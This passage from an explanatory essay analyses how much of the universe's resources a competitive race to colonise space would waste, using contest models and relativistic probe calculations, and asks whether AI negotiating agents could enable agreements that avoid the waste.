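| 100 | 0.0099 | 99% | 50.5% |

With a hundred players, each burns far less than either player did when there were two, but that amount is 99% of what they own. The waste rises because a player who does only a hundredth of the burning takes nearly all of any gain from others. A player who does half of the burning already holds half of Galaxy 2, so burning more partly competes with what they have already burned.

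The waste therefore depends heavily on the number of independent principals. If the hundred players formed two equal blocs, and each bloc shared its costs and winnings, they would burn half of Galaxy 1 instead of 99%, and a single bloc would burn nothing. As Corchón points out, equal players would all gain from a ban on the contest, because each spends resources only to end up with the share they would have had anyway.

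Unequal players might not agree to a ban. If two players face the same costs but one values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other, that player does better by competing than by taking half the prize without a contest. A person with linear preferences might therefore reject an even split that a more easily satisfied rival would welcome.

People in laboratory contests tend to spend even more than the equilibrium amount, which Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, explain partly by overconfidence. When there are many players, each expects only a small chance of winning, and players who overrate their own efforts think extra spending will raise that chance more than it really does. In the simplest version of the model, a hundred players who each overrate their efforts by a tenth would together spend about 109% of what the prize is worth.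 In the contest over Galaxy 2, they would use up all of Galaxy 1 before they could spend that much. AIs with better judgement could avoid this mistake, but they would save only 1% of Galaxy 1, because a hundred players who judge their chances perfectly still use up the other 99%.

A single contest cannot destroy more than the players already own. However many players compete, they burn at most Galaxy 1, and Galaxy 2 survives. If a thousand new galaxies were available at once, two players would burn all of Galaxy 1 competing for them and still finish with 1,000 of the 1,001 galaxies.

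The loss becomes nearly total if new galaxies come within reach one at a time, so that players can burn what they won in one contest to compete in the next. Suppose a hundred players compete in 99 such contests. They burn 0.99 of a galaxy in each, leaving fewer than two of the hundred galaxies they have reached. Planning ahead does not reduce the loss, because a unit that one player saves is still worth only one unit at the end, however many contests remain.

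Short hops of the kind Hanson assumed could produce such a sequence. Wei Dai suggested that sending ships further than about ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies might be impractical. Colonies in the middle would then keep finding new targets at the edge of their range, and would have reason to burn their resources to get there first.

### When burning more stops winning more

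These results assume that a player who burns more always wins a larger share. In Wei Dai's contest, a player who doubles their spending also doubles their weight against the others. To weaken this link, economists raise each player's spending to a power ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1 before they compare it with everyone else's. If ε is 1, the contest is Wei Dai's. If ε is 0, spending has no effect and everyone gets the same share whatever they burn. From Corchón's solution, the players together burn ε(*n* − 1)/*n* of Galaxy 1:

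| ε | Effect of doubling one's spending on one's weight | Burned by 2 players | Burned by 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises by 100% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 25% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | Rises by 7% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | Rises by 0.7% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

More players still means more waste whenever ε is above zero, but the wasted share never exceeds ε. If ε were 0.01, even eight billion players would leave at least 99% of Galaxy 1 intact.

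The waste also depends on how the contest rewards a narrow lead. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and attributes the part of the prize that survives to chance, which weakens the link between effort and success. It contrasts this with signalling, where people spend to set themselves apart from rivals, and the whole prize is eventually wasted as the number of similar competitors grows. A race to an empty star might be more like signalling than like Wei Dai's contest. If the first to land gets everything, landing a day before the next competitor is worth as much as landing a century before, so each has reason to spend whatever it takes to beat the next fastest.

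That is only possible if using more resources can still bring an earlier arrival, and the speed of light limits how much earlier anyone can arrive. Wei Dai accepts that a probe already very close to that speed gains little by going faster, but thinks players could probably still win a larger share by sending more colony ships, with warships to protect them.

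## The case that a race would burn only a small part

A probe can approach the speed of light but never reach it, so burning more fuel can put it ahead of a slower rival by no more than the rival's lag behind a light beam. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how much fuel this would take. He concluded in *Space races* that powering even a very fast expansion would use little matter compared with what the settlers could reach. The calculation is hard to fault on speed, but it is less reassuring if rivals all fly at top speed and try to win by sending more ships.

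### The price of speed

Suppose settlers own matter with a total mass of *R* and can turn matter completely into energy. They make a fraction *f* of it into probes and burn the rest to launch them. According to relativity, launching a probe of mass *m* takes an energy of (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. The Lorentz factor γ (gamma) is 1 for a probe at rest and grows without limit as the probe's speed approaches *c*. The probes together have a mass of *fR*, and the fuel holds (1 − *f*)*Rc*² of energy, so

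(γ − 1)*fRc*² = (1 − *f*)*Rc*²

This simplifies to γ = 1/*f*. Since the speed for a given γ is *c*√(1 − 1/γ²), the probes travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

The table applies this to a trip of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe:

| Share made into probes (*f*) | Share burned | γ | Speed | Arrives after light by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.87*c* | 155 million years |
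| 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 0.995*c* | 5 million years |
| 0.01 | 99% | 100 | 0.99995*c* | 50,000 years |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.9999995*c* | 500 years |

Settlers who use ten times as much matter per probe cut the delay to about a hundredth. Going from γ = 10 to γ = 100 saves almost 5 million years, but going from γ = 100 to γ = 1,000 saves less than 50,000 years.

These diminishing returns would not stop a race by themselves. If the first to land gets a whole galaxy, arriving 49,500 years sooner may well be worth using ten times the resources. The case that a race would burn only a small part therefore depends on how the resources used compare with those in a galaxy.

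A probe must also carry the fuel it will use to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, landing one kilogram takes a probe of about 2γ kilograms, where γ is the Lorentz factor, which rises with speed. Launching each kilogram of the probe takes γ kilograms of matter, so the total is about 2γ² kilograms for each kilogram that lands. An extreme case is γ = 100 million, above which Sandberg expects serious drag from the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that speed, a probe would finish a billion-year trip less than two seconds behind light. Landing a 30-gram machine would use up about 600 billion tonnes of matter, roughly an asteroid eight kilometres across. The galaxy it reaches would have perhaps a hundred billion stars, so rivals who competed only on speed would have no more travel time to cut long before they had burned a noticeable part of it.

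### Dust, heat and brakes

Real probes would run into trouble at much lower speeds. A grain of dust hits a fast probe like a bomb. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives if the energy of the impact is less than the energy needed to break all its chemical bonds, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. The highest safe γ is then

γ = 1 + *km* / (*m*<sub>dust</sub>*c*²)

where *k* is that energy per kilogram and *m* is the mass of the probe. If the worst grain on the route weighs 2.5 micrograms, a 30-gram probe can travel at only 0.13*c*, a 5-kilogram probe at 0.91*c*, and a one-tonne probe at a γ of nearly 300. A typical grain between the stars is millions of times lighter, so for most of them this limit hardly matters. Racers could also buy more speed by building heavier probes.

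Gas is a problem too, because it hits a fast probe as a beam of protons. Inside a galaxy, at γ = 2, the beam delivers 46,000 watts per square metre, about 34 times as much as sunlight at Earth. A solid cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12. A needle of the same length, with a front of one square centimetre, could reach a γ of 96 before getting that hot. The space between galaxies holds much less gas.

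Braking is hardest for probes with ordinary engines. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how heavy a probe would have to be to bring a 30-gram machine to rest from 0.99*c*. The probe would weigh about 3 kilograms with an antimatter rocket, more than a billion tonnes with nuclear fusion, and more than Jupiter with nuclear fission. Settlers without antimatter would therefore have to fly more slowly or brake another way, for instance by using the target galaxy's magnetic field.

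All of these obstacles reduce the incentive to burn fuel. Once every racer has enough fuel to reach the highest speed a probe can survive, burning more does not get anyone to their destination earlier.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether one solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They imagined robots taking Mercury apart over 31 years and turning it into a swarm of collectors around the Sun. The collectors would capture a third of the Sun's output, and launchers would transfer half of that to the probes.

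| Braking engine | Speed | Mass of a probe | Galaxies in reach | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These figures allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 0.99*c*, where dust would destroy most of them. They also assume that the 30-gram machine can build a civilisation from whatever it lands on. With a 500-tonne machine, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little of the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime.

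Other estimates fall in between. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) assumes 50-tonne probes, mostly shielding, and 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy. Launching trillions of them at 0.9*c* would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output for a few thousand years, equivalent to its full output for a few years.

The same essay uses a rough rule that the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a probe at 0.99*c* could reach 97% of what light can. The rule is too generous, because cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Stuart Armstrong calculated numerically that light can reach 4.71 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years) and a probe launched at 0.99*c* can reach 4.09 billion, so the probe could reach only about 65% of the volume. Even settlers without rivals would therefore gain more from the last 1% of speed than the rule implies.

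Settlers could also extend their reach by stopping to refuel. According to *Space races*, a probe that starts at 0.5*c* gets 86% further if it stops every billion years to regain its speed. Stops help less at speeds very close to *c*.

Sandberg's 2018 report gives a broader estimate, for sending probes to every star. Probes to nearby stars fly more slowly, so that all of them arrive at the same time and only those going furthest approach the speed of light. Settlers would then use 3.7 kilograms of matter for each kilogram of probe. There are about 10²² stars in reach, and a solar system contains about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so one solar system could send each star

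2 × 10³⁰ / (3.7 × 10²²) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁷ kg

of probes. The report gives 5.4 × 10⁶, which is ten times too low and must be a slip, since its figures for a single galaxy and for a supercluster follow correctly from the same formula. The corrected figure is 54,000 tonnes per star, enough for more than ten million 5-kilogram probes. The settlers would have used up one solar system out of 10²².

Higher speeds would make little difference. Settlers who want γ = 100 million instead of γ = 2 need 100 million times as much energy to launch the same probes. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could gather that energy from a region only 464 times as wide.

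### Gathering nearby before going far

Speed takes few resources compared with what the universe contains, but one group may still have more to put into it than another. If two groups know each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a slightly faster probe to every target and win them all. The other group could hide its plans, concentrate on a few targets, or start by collecting more fuel close to home.

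In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups from the same solar system race to a star 200 light years away. The richer group has 80% of the system's resources, leaves immediately at 0.83*c* and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55*c*, at which the trip would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their matter for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather matter for at least 7 years to win, but if it gathers for more than 40, it can't make up the other group's head start.

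This strategy works because the volume that the poorer group controls grows with the cube of the time it spends gathering. It fails if new matter takes too long to put to use. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years for this delay, which would rule out the strategy in this example but would hardly matter in a race over 2 million light years. The richer group could use the same strategy and win, so both groups have reason to gather nearby matter first. Gathering more would stop helping once they had enough to fly as fast as a probe can survive.

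### A few long trips

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also weakens Hanson's argument that natural selection favours reckless settlers. A coasting probe needs hardly any more energy to reach a distant galaxy than a near one, so settlers can aim at every galaxy from home. Each probe that lands sends others to all the stars around it. Settlers would need only two or three generations to reach nearly every star, so selection would have little time to act. Patience is also a smaller disadvantage on long trips. Forty extra years at an oasis is a quarter of the hasty family's 160-year generation in the previous section, but only a 25-millionth of a billion-year trip.

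Racers who make few hops also have few chances to burn what they have won. If everyone launches from the Milky Way, they can destroy at most that one galaxy out of 4 billion. If a hundred groups then landed in each new galaxy, and each burned the star it landed on to compete for the rest, the galaxy would lose only a hundred stars out of a few hundred billion. The loss grows with the number of competitors. If each of eight billion people sent a probe to every galaxy, and each probe burned one star after landing, a galaxy like the Milky Way would lose about 3% of its stars.

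Speed can decide who gets the most, even without many generations. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models civilisations that arise in different places and expand at different speeds. Those that expand fast tend to dominate the universe, even if they are few. Slow expansion is tempting because it takes almost no resources. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that one launch a year at a hundredth of the speed of light for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. But such a probe needs 10 million years to cross the galaxy, while a rival travelling at close to the speed of light needs 100,000. People who want a share would have to expand fast, but they would not have to burn most of the resources they gained.

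### Locusts and patient settlers

Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, made a different argument in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians, named after a Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to win almost as much of the universe as the Locusts, because they could race just as hard until they reached the most distant galaxies and create those lives afterwards.

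The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do after the race. Any probe that can build a civilisation already needs an enormous store of information, and Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might enlarge it by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days. Chance differences, such as a collision or a longer gap between stars, would matter far more.

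Such a small handicap would not be decisive, because cosmic expansion leaves only some billions of light years to race over. In an endless race it would be, since over a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind and the Locusts would surround them. Digital probes are also much less likely than living things to drift towards other goals, because they can check their instructions against spare copies.

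Shulman added that the reason to burn resources fades as the universe fills up, because fewer galaxies are left to win and nobody gains by burning the last one. The Locusts might keep burning resources anyway, for example by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the frontier move a trillionth faster, but the Eudaimonians would stop well before that. One reader replied that stopping early takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

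His argument shows that patient settlers can keep their share, but not how much of it will be left. While the race lasts, the Eudaimonians have to copy any Locust tactic that noticeably improves the chances of winning. They lose almost nothing if that means flying at 0.99*c*, but they lose far more if they have to use up most of each galaxy to win the next.

### The disagreement in 2026

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was optimistic in the 2026 discussion where Wei Dai proposed the contest for Galaxy 2. Greenblatt thought that settlers would burn only a small fraction of their resources even if they never negotiated, because a very small fraction is enough to send an absurd number of probes at nearly top speed. Greenblatt had not examined this view closely and did not hold it with much confidence.

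Wei Dai first replied with an argument, written by a language model, that racers would have to turn almost everything they own into propulsion because the energy a probe needs grows without limit near the speed of light. The energy does grow this way, but the conclusion does not follow, because a racer has no reason to spend resources on extra speed that saves no useful time. With the asteroid in the earlier example, a probe would already arrive within two seconds of light.

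The philosopher Toby Ord once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would squander most of the galaxy's resources. After spending some time on the question the year before, he lowered the chance to about 30%. He noted that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost and are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Racers might use most of the starlight that shines during the race, but a race across the galaxy at close to the speed of light takes about 100,000 years. In that time, a star like the Sun gives off a hundred-thousandth of the light it will produce in its life, and less than a hundred-millionth of the energy contained in its mass.

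Ord also doubted Hanson's selection argument, because probes could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops. He was less sure about travel between galaxies, and he thought a contest over numbers of ships might still be very wasteful.

### More ships instead of faster ones

Like Wei Dai, Sandberg allows that racers who can go no faster may send more probes instead. They might treat probes as "lottery tickets", each with some chance of being the first to arrive safely. Someone who sends twice as many probes has twice the odds of winning. This is Wei Dai's contest with ε equal to 1, in which a hundred players burn 99% of Galaxy 1. A speed limit alone therefore does not make the contest harmless.

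However, if luck on the way makes arrival times differ by about a year, a probe that leaves ten years after the others has almost no chance of arriving first, so only the energy available in roughly the first year matters. A year of sunlight would be enough to launch about 150,000 of the antimatter probes in the table above to every galaxy in reach, and it is only a ten-billionth of the light the Sun gives off in its life.

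Wei Dai suggested that settlers might not have to wait for a star to release its energy as sunlight. In theory, black holes slowly turn their mass into radiation, and smaller ones do it faster. Settlers who fed a star into small black holes might be able to extract its energy quickly, and could then use the whole star to launch probes. Armstrong and Sandberg did not assume such technology. In a later report, Sandberg does assume that an advanced civilisation can freely turn matter into energy, which makes probes easy to launch but also makes it possible to waste entire stars on them.

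### Many short hops

A race with only two or three hops would still waste little, however fast settlers could harvest stars, so it matters whether probes can cross billions of light years in one trip. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumption about dust as one of the weakest parts of their design. At 0.99*c* and the greatest distance, they expect about one probe in 31 to arrive. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, so with ten times as much dust, each galaxy would need about 700 trillion probes. Launching them all from one solar system would take the energy of some 5 billion years of sunlight.

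Settlers would then have to advance in stages. Under Wei Dai's limit, each hop could cover at most ten times the average distance between galaxies, or about 140 million light years by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of bright galaxies. Settlers would need nearly a hundred hops to get to the farthest galaxies a probe at 0.99*c* can reach. After each hop, the settlers at the front would own a shell of galaxies and compete for the next, slightly larger shell. If they burned all of each shell to win the next, only the last shell would survive, with about 3% of the galaxies within reach.

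Probes might also refuel without stopping. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* describes probes that scoop up thin gas as they fly. A probe that could copy itself on the way might land all over a galaxy at once, while one that stopped at a central star would need about 50,000 more years to reach the edges. But a probe that refueled in flight would have to bring everything it collected up to its own speed, which takes a lot of energy, and it would throw other matter backwards. Later settlers might find that matter hard to use.

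### A calculation that would decide it

A decisive calculation would need to know how far a probe can travel in one trip, how quickly a colony can turn stars into launches, and how much an extra ship at top speed adds to its owner's share. The last of these is ε. Rough figures for a hundred groups show how much depends on them:

| Longest trip | Energy for each launch | ε | Most that the race could burn |
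|---|---|---|---|
| Across the reachable universe | Any | Any | Less than a billionth |
| 140 million light years | A million years of starlight | Any | About 0.01% of the starlight |
| 140 million light years | Whole stars | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 140 million light years | Whole stars | 1 | About 97% |

Among these cases, the loss is large only in the last row, which combines short trips and fast harvesting with a real advantage for whoever sends the most ships. Speed alone does not produce a large loss. Better measurements of the dust between galaxies would help show whether short trips are necessary. The value of ε depends partly on whether the first probe to land can hold a star against a later fleet. Sandberg assumes that it can, because its owner could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers came for. If so, warships would be useless, but every early ticket would be more valuable.

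Although a race to settle space would use up only a small part of its resources, Sandberg did not think it safe to let people settle however they liked. He warned of major waste if they lost contact with each other before they had good ground rules.

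## The case that personal AIs could bargain their way out

Rivals who are still in contact could agree on ground rules before anyone launches a probe. Both players in the contest for Galaxy 2, for instance, would gain from calling it off. Many deals that would benefit everyone involved fall through today because it takes too much time and money to find everyone affected, agree on terms and check that people keep their word. Optimists expect personal AIs to do all of this with very little time or money.

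### Coase's argument

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle harms by bargaining. Suppose a factory earns 50 a night from a late shift, and the noise costs its only neighbour 80. If the factory has the right to make noise, the neighbour can pay it 60 to stop, and both are better off. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the factory would have to offer at least 80 for permission, which is more than the shift earns. The shift ends in both cases. If the noise cost the neighbour only 30, the shift would continue whoever had the right. Economists call this result, that the right affects who pays but not whether the shift runs, the Coase theorem.

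The theorem works only if everyone knows who holds the right, trusts the other side to keep the bargain, and can bargain at almost no cost. Andrei and Garlappi (2025) note in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that the approach falters under uncertainty and disagreement. Wealth also affects the price. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash now and so sells a rich factory the right to pollute. The price then reflects the farmer's poverty as well as the harm.

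The cost of bargaining matters most when harm is spread thinly over many people. In the earlier example of a thousand people, whoever acts comes out 9.9 ahead, and the other 999 together lose 99.9. If each bystander paid the actor 0.02, the actor would receive 19.98 and hold back, and each bystander would save 0.08. But stopping the action produces a total gain of only 90, so the deal is not worth making if taking part costs more than 0.09 per person on average. When all thousand face the same temptation, the payments cancel out and the deal becomes a mutual promise to hold back.

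### What AI delegates would change

Krier imagines that everyone has an AI advocate that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate with millions of others instantly. If a family has a child with asthma, their advocate sets a fee for diesel trucks that enter their street. A delivery truck's AI compares this fee with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to the hospital, the other advocates drop their prices to let her through. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the advocates of 10,000 residents find each other and name a joint price.

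Economists have begun to take the idea seriously. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and transacting. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA for agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a fair way for agents to divide resources, but warn that an economy of agents could also worsen inequality.

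Easy negotiation is not enough if people can break their promises. For small deals, Krier suggests that agents could pay deposits, which software releases once both sides have done their part, and that cheats would lose their reputation. If the trucking company still refuses to pay, a court has to make it. Krier therefore relies on the state to guarantee contracts and basic rights, and to ban actions too dangerous to price, such as making a deadly pathogen. Krier acknowledges that nobody can enforce a contract against the state itself. Forethought goes further and expects superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, so that parties would not need to trust each other.

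### Trials with real people

AIs have already bargained for people on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's AI model, Claude, traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, then haggled without consulting them again. The Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people generally rated the deals as fair.

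In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. If people can't tell they are getting worse terms, they have little reason to demand a better agent, and competition between providers may not close the gap. Krier proposes that governments pay for a basic agent for everyone, much as they pay for public defenders.

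A good negotiator also needs to know what the person it represents wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with them. Given two books, an agent picked the one its person preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the employees, rather than because they traded badly.

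Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, who could not see each other's values. Groups without AI had captured 54% of the possible gains in an earlier experiment. When players could let an AI take their turns, the figure rose by about 8 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. An AI that only gave advice made almost no difference, because players often changed or ignored its suggestions. Even so, 44% of players preferred the adviser, and only 19% preferred the AI that took their turns. In simulations where AIs played every turn, they captured only 60% of the gains. Newer models would probably do better, but only if people let them make the trades.

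More agents can make bargaining harder. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent in a group one good and had it seek another. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts at barter succeeded. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much, and the IOUs never came to be used as money. Once the experimenters set up an exchange with money, every trade succeeded. The agents did not create such an institution themselves, even though they could explain why money would help.

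These trials involved private goods, which buyers and sellers can exchange without anyone else's consent. An agreement to limit the use of a shared resource also has to bind people who would rather leave the cutting back to others.

### An agreement over Galaxy 2

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that there is reason for hope about races into space and other negative-sum competition, because every party would prefer to end it. The parties only have to foresee the waste and credibly commit to avoiding it, which he expects better technology to make easier. The exception is anyone with locust-like values, who wants to burn resources for the sake of it and has nothing to gain from a truce.

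But a party can want the agreement and still gain by breaking it. If A and B promise to burn nothing, either can still take all of Galaxy 2 by secretly burning a trifle. The temptation grows with the number of players:

| Players | Each gets if nobody burns | Each gets in a full contest | A lone secret defector gets | Chance of getting caught that would deter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 33% |
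| 10 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.0101 | 1.01 | 98% |

The last column assumes that a defector loses everything if caught and keeps everything otherwise. With a hundred players, the agreement roughly doubles what each would get from fighting, but cheating without being caught yields fifty times as much as keeping the agreement. Among billions of players, even a tiny chance of escaping punishment would tempt someone with linear preferences.

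Two players could manage without punishment if each saw what the other did and had time to respond. When A burns *c*<sub>A</sub>, B's best reply is to burn until the total reaches √*c*<sub>A</sub>, according to the equilibrium condition for the contest. A's share of Galaxy 2 is then *c*<sub>A</sub>/√*c*<sub>A</sub> = √*c*<sub>A</sub>, and A finishes with

0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub> + √*c*<sub>A</sub>

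A gets at most 0.75 by cheating, and reaches that by burning a quarter of a galaxy. A would have had 1 by keeping the agreement, so cheating leaves A worse off. If there were a hundred players who could all respond in time, a cheat would likewise end up with about 0.01, half of what it would get under peace.

The agreement therefore depends on how quickly the players find out that someone has broken it. If B lives near A's launch site, B can respond almost at once. If B lives on the other side of the galaxy, 50,000 light years away, A's probes have been travelling for 50,000 years by the time B sees them leave. AIs that monitor every launch site could remove this delay, but the players would have to install them before spreading out.

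### Players who refuse to sign

Because any player can spoil an agreement, each also has leverage before it starts. With a hundred players, peace would leave two galaxies for everyone to share, while a full contest would leave any ninety-nine of them with about one galaxy in total. One hold-out could therefore demand a whole galaxy, fifty times an equal share, in return for signing, and the others would be no worse off than if they fought. If two players make this demand, nothing is left for anyone else, and the deal collapses.

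The ninety-nine could compete as a bloc without the hold-out. The hold-out would burn its entire hundredth of Galaxy 1, the bloc would burn 0.09 of the galaxy, and the bloc would win nine-tenths of Galaxy 2. Each member would finish with about 0.018 of a galaxy, close to the 0.02 each would have under a universal peace. So an agreement can prevent most of the waste without including everyone. But the hold-out would finish with 0.1, five times what it would have got by signing, and every member would notice that they could gain by leaving.

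The bloc would have to be ready to burn 0.49 of a galaxy in response to a refusal to make refusing no better than signing. Carrying out this threat would hurt the bloc too, so a hold-out might not believe it. If the bloc's AIs could prove that their commitment to carry it out was binding, they would probably never have to do so.

Krier illustrates the problem of hold-outs with a developer who wants to build in a residential neighbourhood and must pay every homeowner to agree. One owner could demand an absurd sum. Krier suggests that the owners form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the answers into a single offer. All members receive the same price, so an owner who exaggerates risks losing the deal and is supposed to gain nothing if it goes through. But if the price has to satisfy everyone, the owner with the highest minimum sets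 it and can still profit from exaggerating. If it does not, some owners have to accept less than their minimum. Krier's other remedy is to tax owners on whatever price they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive but requires somebody with the power to tax.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Bargaining could prevent waste, and Forethought argues that it could also greatly increase what people get from the resources they already own, because many of them care slightly about the same things. These include moral public goods, which are outcomes that many people value on moral grounds, whoever pays for them, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

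Consider a thousand people who each have one unit to spend. A unit spent on their own project is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. A unit spent on a shared ideal is worth 0.01 to every one of them. Each person faces these results:

| | Nobody else pays | The other 999 pay |
|---|---|---|
| You pay for the ideal | 0.01 | 10 |
| You pay for your own project | 1 | 10.99 |

Each person does better by 0.99 in both columns by paying for their own project, so nobody pays for the ideal and everyone finishes with 1. A joint pledge to pay for the ideal would give each of them 10 for the same unit. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, although no resource runs out.

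A pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to let others pay, because a single refusal cancels it. For the same reason, it is fragile. If each person signs with a probability of 99.9%, all thousand do so only 37% of the time. Forethought therefore examines a pledge that takes effect once 900 people have signed. One signature now makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. It then brings the signer 900 × 0.01 − 1 = 8. If 900 or more others sign, the signer loses 1 for nothing, since in this model any money above the target goes to waste. People are torn between signing and not signing when

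8 × *P*(exactly 899 others sign) = *P*(at least 900 others sign)

This is true when each of them signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the pledge then takes effect only about a third of the time. Larger gains do not always make the pledge more likely to take effect. If 100 million people each value a unit of the ideal at 0.00001, a successful pledge would return 900 for 1, but its chance of success is about one in 100,000.

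Better AI might help, since much of the trouble comes from not knowing who will sign a pledge. An AI that could predict everyone's answer could offer a unanimous pledge to exactly those who would accept. But people who expected this could have their own minds altered so that they no longer cared about the ideal. The AI would leave them out, and only the others would contribute to something they had all wanted. Everyone has the same incentive to avoid contributing, so the pledge might fail again. The organiser could promise to include anyone who had ever cared, but then people might race to commit themselves first.

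For these reasons, Forethought prefers a government that taxes people to fund shared ideals they vote for, although a minority would then pay for things it does not value. It also prefers to spread power widely. In the example, a pledge among fewer than a hundred people returns less than each person gives, while one among a million returns 10,000 times as much as each gives. Having more people therefore increases both the gains from agreeing and, in a contest like the one over Galaxy 2, the waste from failing to agree.

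People may also be able to cooperate without contracts if they treat their own choices as evidence of what others who reason the same way will choose. Someone who expected more than a hundred people to decide as they did would then pay for the ideal, and would no longer expect those others to pay if they didn't. Forethought applies this idea mainly to distant civilisations that could never communicate. It works only for people who accept the disputed view that it is rational to act on such evidence even though their decision does not cause anyone else's.

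The gains also depend on how people give and what they value. People who set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes, as many seem to do today, would not spend more on a shared ideal just because a pledge multiplied the effect of their spending. And if people had no ideals in common after reflection, they would have no reason to make such pledges.

### Trade between different moral views

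People who disagree about morality can still make deals that both sides believe make the world better. Toby Ord called this moral trade in a 2015 paper. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Similarly, people who want an ordinary utopia could have the Milky Way, and those who want as much happiness as possible could have every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get almost everything they want. Groups could also trade because they differ in how much risk they accept or how soon they want their share.

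Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trade is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible, but they doubt it would work well among people with linear preferences. Suppose two such people have a galaxy each and fill both with something that serves both their ideals. If it is worth *h* per galaxy to each of them, where 1 is the value of their own ideal, they each get 2*h* instead of 1. They gain only if *h* is more than 0.5, and at most they double what they had. If each ideal calls for a very specific use of a galaxy, a compromise may well be worth less than half as much to them. A moral public good can overcome this limit because many people value it. A thousand people with a galaxy each would all gain if it were worth more than 0.001 per galaxy to each of them.

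Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her part of what he owns. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed. Binding commitments help people keep agreements, but they also make such threats more believable. Carrying out threats would do great harm even if it took only a small share of resources. If a unit spent on cruelty does ten times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, spending one unit in eleven on cruelty cancels out the good from the other ten. A legal system could ban threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last.

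Trade can also fail because a majority bans what a minority values most, or because so few people hold power that none of them bargains for the best ideals. MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value. His estimate reflects losses from mistaken values as well as failed bargains.

### Those who cannot bargain

An AI can bargain only for someone who has goals and something to offer. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise or strike. Forethought adds that people may design digital minds to serve them without complaint, even if serving is bad for those minds. A minority who cared about such minds could pay others, perhaps cheaply, to treat them better. How well the minds fared would then depend on how much that minority owned and chose to spend.

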